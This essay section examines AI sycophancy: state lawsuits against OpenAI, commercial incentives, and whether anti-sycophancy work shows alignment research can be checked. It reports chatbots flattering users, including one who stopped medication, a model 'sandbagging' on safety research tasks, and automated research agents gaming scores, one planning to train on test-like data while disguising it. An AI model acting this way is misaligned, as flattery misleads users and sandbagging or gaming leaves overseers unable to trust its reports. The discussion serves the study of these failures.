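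On 14 October, eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) quotes prosecutors describing a "reckless pursuit of profit". If the allegations are true, OpenAI was sued because it gave in to commercial pressure to make ChatGPT flatter its users.

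The states' suits could cost OpenAI a lot of money. They came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That would be more than five months of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $40 billion a year in August 2026 (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI’s Reset*). But far more states had joined together against Meta, whose 2023 litigation involved 42 attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

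Lawsuits don't necessarily make a company reduce sycophancy. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties, but their complaints also cover dangerous medical advice and encouragement of violence. OpenAI's response emphasised parental controls, reminders to take a break and protections for younger users, all of which a company could add without flattering adults any less.

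The dates also limit how much lawsuits can explain. When Raine's parents sued, OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier and had already released GPT-5, so it wasn't responding to their lawsuit, though it may have anticipated lawsuits. Lawsuits are more likely to have influenced the withdrawal of GPT-4o in February 2026, because the cases were pending and officials were reportedly worried about the model's harms.

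### Customers who need correct answers

We expect professional customers to put more pressure on companies to reduce sycophancy than people seeking personal advice do, at least about facts and the quality of work. A programmer who asks whether code is safe to release has little use for a model that always says yes. If the code fails, the programmer finds out and may blame the model. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister may never learn that the advice was bad.

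This fits the experiments, in which raters usually preferred a correction when they could recognise the error, and participants asking about a personal conflict preferred endorsement. It also means that one company could face opposite pressures over the two kinds of sycophancy, because business customers might reward a model that keeps its correct answers while consumers might reward one that takes their side.

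Revenue figures don't show whether reducing sycophancy helps a company commercially. Anthropic publishes more about sycophancy than most of its competitors, and according to eWeek, which cites TIME, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, well above OpenAI's. But customers could be choosing Claude because it writes better code, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is popular with developers.

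The idea that businesses pay for less sycophancy is plausible but unproven. OpenAI's published A/B results for GPT-5 compared paying and free users, but they measured how often the model was sycophantic, not whether anyone valued the improvement. Firm evidence would come from letting customers choose between two versions of a model that differ only in sycophancy, then recording what they pay or whether they renew their contracts.

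Some professional users who complained about GPT-5 wanted GPT-4o back because the change had disrupted their work. They may have had no interest in flattery, but their complaints still added to the pressure to restore a more flattering model.

### Who invents, who measures and who ships

Work against sycophancy includes inventing methods, measuring the problem and shipping fixes. Different people do these things for different reasons, so whether the work would have happened without commercial pressure depends on which kind we mean.

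Most of the methods would probably exist without commercial pressure. Ajeya Cotra raised the problem of sycophancy in a 2021 blog post about why alignment might be hard, more than a year before ChatGPT made chatbots a mass-market product. By October 2023, Sharma and colleagues had listed several possible remedies, including training on synthetic data, steering a model's internal activity, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Nina Rimsky had described the steering work in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, which anyone could read and use for free.

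Sharma and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy by adding a user request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation before Claude 2's preference model scored a response. When they used the scores to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were consistently less sycophantic than those chosen without the added request.

Publishing a method gives it to competitors, which makes little sense if a company wants to be the only one selling a less sycophantic model. It might still publish to attract researchers or improve its reputation. Most of the paper's contributors worked at Anthropic, so the research did have a commercial connection. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, helped pay for the computing, and OpenAI gave the team free access to its models. The paper also reported results that were unflattering to Anthropic, including that Claude 1.3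 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers.

Researchers also began measuring sycophancy without a scandal to prompt them. Anthropic had a sycophancy test in 2022, and researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon universities ran the experiments in *Science*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI staff were already working on sycophancy tests when the April update went wrong, and that the company then decided it needed them urgently. Public embarrassment seems mainly to have made OpenAI start testing its releases for sycophancy sooner than it otherwise would have.

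Outside researchers can test a model, but they can't see how often it flatters its actual users or whether those users come back more often. Only the companies have this information, and they have commercial reasons not to share it. The states' subpoena might reveal some of it, which would improve the measurement of sycophancy.

Commercial pressure matters most when a company decides what to ship. OpenAI shipped its April 2025 update even though remedies for sycophancy had been published well over a year earlier. It described part of its fix in terms of product quality, as giving more weight to "long-term user satisfaction".

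OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating and many users disliked the result, which seems to be evidence of a different driver. Some of the people involved clearly cared about the harm. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues in June 2025 about his team's work to protect vulnerable users, several told him afterwards how much it mattered, and some described the experiences of relatives or friends. Those conversations help explain why they valued the work, but we can't infer from them why executives funded it.

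It is also unclear whether OpenAI anticipated how users would react to GPT-5. Altman seemed surprised by the backlash, according to Platformer, and if the company didn't expect to lose anything, the release wasn't a sacrifice. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o six months later, it expected people to be upset, and staff discussed how to break the news respectfully. By then, though, few users still chose the model and OpenAI was facing more than a dozen lawsuits, so the decision also made commercial sense.

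Anthropic released Sonnet 5 even though testers complained about its cooler tone, which makes it a slightly better example of a company knowingly accepting a commercial disadvantage. But complaints in a pilot test don't show that Anthropic expected to lose customers, and the model's other improvements may have mattered far more to paying customers.

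## What sycophancy shows about how well alignment research can be checked

AI companies want AI systems to do much of their alignment research because human researchers are few and slow. Whether this can work depends partly on how well people can check the results. In capabilities research, an AI agent can try an idea, see whether a test score rises, and try again. If alignment research has no equally reliable check, the same agents will speed up capabilities more than alignment, and people may accept wrong alignment results.

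Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they look at whether a metric improved. In normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they can keep correcting their answers with experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or planning an overall safety strategy, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about handing it to AI systems, but worries most about the conceptual part. The essay also lists reducing a model's rate of sycophancy as an example of alignment work that can be number-go-up.

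Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are more pessimistic. Researchers cannot safely put a very advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about the system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people make systematic errors in some of these judgements, and that AI agents trained on human approval will therefore make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

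Sycophancy looks like evidence for the more hopeful view, because researchers have scores for it and companies have improved those scores. How much this supports optimism about other alignment problems depends on why the improvement could be checked.

### The argument at its strongest

The argument against the sceptics had three lines:

1. Researchers can score sycophancy.
2. Across models, the score does not rise with capability.
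3. So some alignment work is checkable, and is not capabilities work in disguise.

Line 3 contains two claims, one about checking and one about disguise, and they need different support. Line 1 is enough for the claim about checking, because if anyone can run a test, anyone can see whether a new model does better on it, however the score relates to capability. Line 2 matters only for the claim about disguise and isn't enough to establish it, because a training method can raise both the test score and the capability score even when the two are unrelated across models. Line 2 is also true of only some tests. It held for the 2024 opinion test, but more capable models have done better at rejecting false theorems.

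Sycophancy is still a good example. Outsiders can use the tests to challenge a company's account of its own model. After OpenAI reported large improvements in GPT-5, outsiders found that it was substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Companies also can't rely on ordinary progress to solve the whole problem, since small and large models scored about the same on social sycophancy in 2025. And a model that flatters less gets the same score whether the company acted to avoid bad press or out of concern for users.

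AI agents have even reduced sycophancy without any feedback from customers. It was one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues gave to their automated researchers, which trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, and tried to improve three test scores at once. In one test, the user states a belief and the model has to keep to the right answer. Another checks whether the model's comments on a piece of writing depend on whether the user likes it, and the last uses ELEPHANT's forum disputes. On each test, the agents' score was

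$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

with 1 being a perfect result. The best method closed 26.4% of the headroom, using a geometric mean over the tests. This mean is zero if any test fails to improve, so a method can't win by doing well on just one. The trained model also beat the original on a fourth test that the agents never saw.

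### Two meanings of "in disguise"

A sceptic who calls alignment work "capabilities work in disguise" might mean that it raises capability scores, or that it is product work a company would pay for anyway. Work on sycophancy can fit the second description without fitting the first. For example, a model that learns to ask about savings before it praises someone for resigning has not become better at maths, but some customers will value it more.

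The charges apply more strongly to some kinds of sycophancy than to others. Training against factual sycophancy is the most open to both, because more capable models tend to be better at keeping a correct answer and programmers have an obvious use for a model that does so. Social sycophancy is a better counterexample, because capability has not clearly reduced it and many consumers dislike the fix. But it has no answer key, so work on it is harder to score and check than work on factual sycophancy, which is easier to dismiss as ordinary product development.

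Product work can still be good alignment work, but the second charge matters because people want to generalise from sycophancy to problems that customers don't notice or care about. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical research, which finds out what makes systems more aligned, from direct alignment work, which makes a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt compares the first to science and the second to engineering. By that division, most of what OpenAI did about sycophancy was engineering on a product, and we can infer little from its success about how well people can check the science.

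### What ChatGPT's users could see

OpenAI's formal tests had found nothing wrong with the April 2025 update. Users, who numbered about 500 million a week, exposed the problem within days.

Large numbers are very good at exposing rare faults. Let $N$ be the number of conversations, $p$ the share in which a fault occurs, and $q$ the chance that a user who meets the fault recognises it. Then

$$\text{expected number of recognised faults} = N \times p \times q$$

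Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000. A company that reads 1,000 test conversations has a 1% chance of seeing it. The fault would occur in 5,000 of 500 million conversations, and if one user in ten recognised it, 500 people could complain. But if users can't recognise the fault, $q$ is zero, and having more users doesn't help.

The April update's worst responses had a high $q$, because anyone could see that a "soggy cereal cafe" did not deserve praise. Milder flattery, like that of the March version of GPT-4o, is harder to recognise, and many people enjoy it.

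User feedback in April was also mixed. The A/B test had favoured the update, but some people read particular replies, thought about whether they were good advice, and complained in public. Those complaints were the useful check, and an average of everyone's ratings would have hidden them.

Users would never notice some faults. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra had been "sandbagging" on safety research tasks, which means doing worse than it could. Someone asking ChatGPT for a recipe could not have noticed this. The case also shows that a fault can be found without millions of users, although nobody knows how many similar faults remain undetected.

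Releasing a model to find out whether it has a fault may be too dangerous, even when users could see the fault. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. A company that wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with virtual money, then with real money, and finally try to raise the value of a company. Each step gives more direct feedback at a higher but usually bearable risk. With a superintelligent system, the most direct test of alignment would be to release it and see whether a catastrophe follows.

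With sycophancy, OpenAI could get direct feedback at fairly low risk to itself. It released the update, saw what happened, restored the old version and could try again. The risk was higher for users, including one whom ChatGPT praised after they said they had stopped taking their medication. Carlsmith similarly argues that researchers can rerun a capabilities experiment ruined by an AI agent's mistake, but a mistake in the case for a dangerous system's safety might leave them with no second chance.

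Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is why alignment can't rely on science's usual way of correcting itself. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o doesn't count against this argument, because the company could survive and correct its error.

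### Where the effort and the checks came from

A defender of the example can reply that although commercial interest and embarrassment gave OpenAI a reason to train GPT-5 differently, separate tests showed whether the training had worked.

| Step | Why people did it | How they could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Building early tests (2022 and 2023) | Mostly research on alignment | Answer keys, and comparing answers with and without the user's opinion |
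| Finding the fault in the April 2025 update | Users were amused, annoyed or worried | They read ChatGPT's replies |
| Withdrawing the update | Public complaints | OpenAI monitored the model for two days |
| Training GPT-5 against sycophancy | Embarrassment, and perhaps concern for users | An automatic scorer rated test messages and real conversations |
| Testing models with ELEPHANT | Academic research | Human replies and forum verdicts gave a standard for comparison |
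| Having AI agents train against sycophancy (2026) | Research on automating alignment | An unseen test and simulated conversations |

The reply is right about most of these steps, since answer keys and human comparison groups would work just as well if no company sold chatbots. The clear exception is the discovery of the fault in April, which depended on a product with hundreds of millions of users.

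Commercial use also helped companies choose what to test and check whether the results applied in practice, though it didn't make the tests valid. Anthropic sampled a million real conversations and learned that Claude was especially sycophantic when people pushed back on relationship advice. Researchers without customers could have written a test for this, but they might not have known to. OpenAI likewise used real conversations to see whether GPT-5's improvement extended beyond its fixed set of test messages.

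### Checking a score and checking the fault behind it

Researchers can expect many more alignment scores to rise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one. The goal was to recover as much as possible of the performance lost by using the weak teacher. Two human researchers recovered 23% of that loss in seven days. Claude agents then recovered 97% in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

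frmsaul wants to extend this approach with a large benchmark of safety research tasks that have a numeric, easily verified result. Because anyone could check the answers, people could give such tasks even to AI systems they don't trust. Humans would still decide which numbers are worth improving. frmsaul also names problems that are hard to turn into a score, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

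A rising score can be misleading even when nobody cheats. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) using only one test, the best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that test. On two other tests of the same problem, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second.

Something similar happened with sycophancy when Chen and colleagues restricted their search to unusual training methods. The winning method scored higher on the three main tests than the winner of the unrestricted search. But in simulated conversations, its model was more sycophantic than the unrestricted winner's and only slightly less sycophantic than the original model. Anyone who looked only at the test scores would have picked the worse model. The simulated conversations revealed the problem, which is encouraging, but another language model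 ran and judged them, so they are a proxy too.

The agents did reduce sycophancy, but the overall figure of 26.4% also hides how uneven the improvement was. The unrestricted winner closed 67.7% of the headroom on comments about writing and 33.3% on forum disputes. Because the overall figure is the geometric mean of three results, the winner must have closed only about 8% on keeping to the right answer.

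Cheating adds to the problem. Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent planned to train on examples resembling a sycophancy test and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". No method that involved cheating became a reported winner, but Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

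Tests also can't establish that a model will never flatter anyone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that people may solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions without gaining any general guarantee. It cites a proof that checking a nontrivial alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard for simple neural networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. This is a worst-case result, so some systems may still be easy to verify. In practice, researchers test a sample of conversations and hope the rest are similar.

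Sycophancy is hardest to check when the AI system is the researcher. Carlsmith lists it among the ways automated alignment research could fail, because an agent may produce work that appeals to its evaluators' biases. A reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay gave the example of a model reviewing a paper. A researcher can usually verify the model's claim that an important idea is missing, but if the model says the paper looks good, the researcher has no answer key to verify that nothing is missing, and is also the person being flattered.

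Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that the same problem affects capabilities research and other sciences, because this gives companies a strong economic reason to work on it. But that incentive doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a check that works.

Sycophancy results can therefore be checked when people have already described the behaviour and can recognise it in a conversation. Even then, checking them requires several different tests, including at least one that the developers did not optimise for. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls measuring the success of alignment research enormously challenging, but points to benchmarks that quantify common failures, including sycophancy.

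### Whether the work is distinct from capabilities work

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a comparison of GPT-5 or Opus 4.7 with and without training against sycophancy. Chen and colleagues compared their small model before and after training, but they rejected a method only if it reduced capability, so they would have accepted one that made the model much more capable.

A large hidden gain in capability is unlikely here, though. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. In 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, the model learned from non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. The model's instruction-following score also fell with the winning method. The work on this small model was therefore probably not capabilities work in the first sense. Whether that is also true of the training at OpenAI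 and Anthropic is unknown.

The distinction between alignment and capabilities is less clear for automated researchers than for research results. According to Cotton-Barratt, an AI system needs very similar skills to automate empirical alignment research and capabilities research. A company could therefore develop better automated researchers to reduce sycophancy, and then use them mainly to build stronger models. frmsaul acknowledges that safety research can speed up capabilities, and gives training on human feedback as the standard example, but expects the extra effect to be small because companies already spend so much on capabilities.

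Much of the work on sycophancy is product work in disguise, in the second sense of that phrase, and the scores could not show otherwise. This would be a problem for the claim that companies did the work purely for safety, but not for the claim that the training changed how models behave.

### Whether it would happen without a market

Researchers would probably have invented tests and training methods for sycophancy without commercial pressure, since they had started before ChatGPT existed. The case can't show whether companies would have used those methods on their models without it, because they made every major decision to release or withdraw a sycophantic model in a market where both flattery and the backlash against it affected their prospects.

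There is less work to observe on problems that are further from any product. The forum post *PSA* argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, apart from the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, a newly announced group and a few individuals. That count depends on a narrow definition of direct work, and people who study today's models may learn things that apply to later ones. But if the post is roughly right, commercial demand has not produced much of this work so far.

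More capable AI agents might make such work cheap enough to do even if there is no market for it. Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their automated researchers costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human experts. But *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the main obstacles to automated alignment research are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. Even with cheap agents, people would still have to decide which problems deserve attention, and companies would have to be willing to delay a release because of what the agents find.

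frmsaul's answer is to create competition on purpose. A public leaderboard for safety research could give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a reason to compete over whose model is the best safety researcher, and at least two small companies already specialise in safety research tasks for AI systems. This might supply effort for problems that ordinary customers never see. It would also reward whatever the leaderboard measures, much as LM Arena rewarded GPT-4o for being popular.

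Stronger evidence would come from a company that accepted a real loss to fix a fault its customers could not see. The fault would need a reliable test, and the company would have to publish how the fix affected capability and usefulness. The work on sycophancy meets the testing condition for some kinds of flattery, but customers and critics have been watching it from the start.
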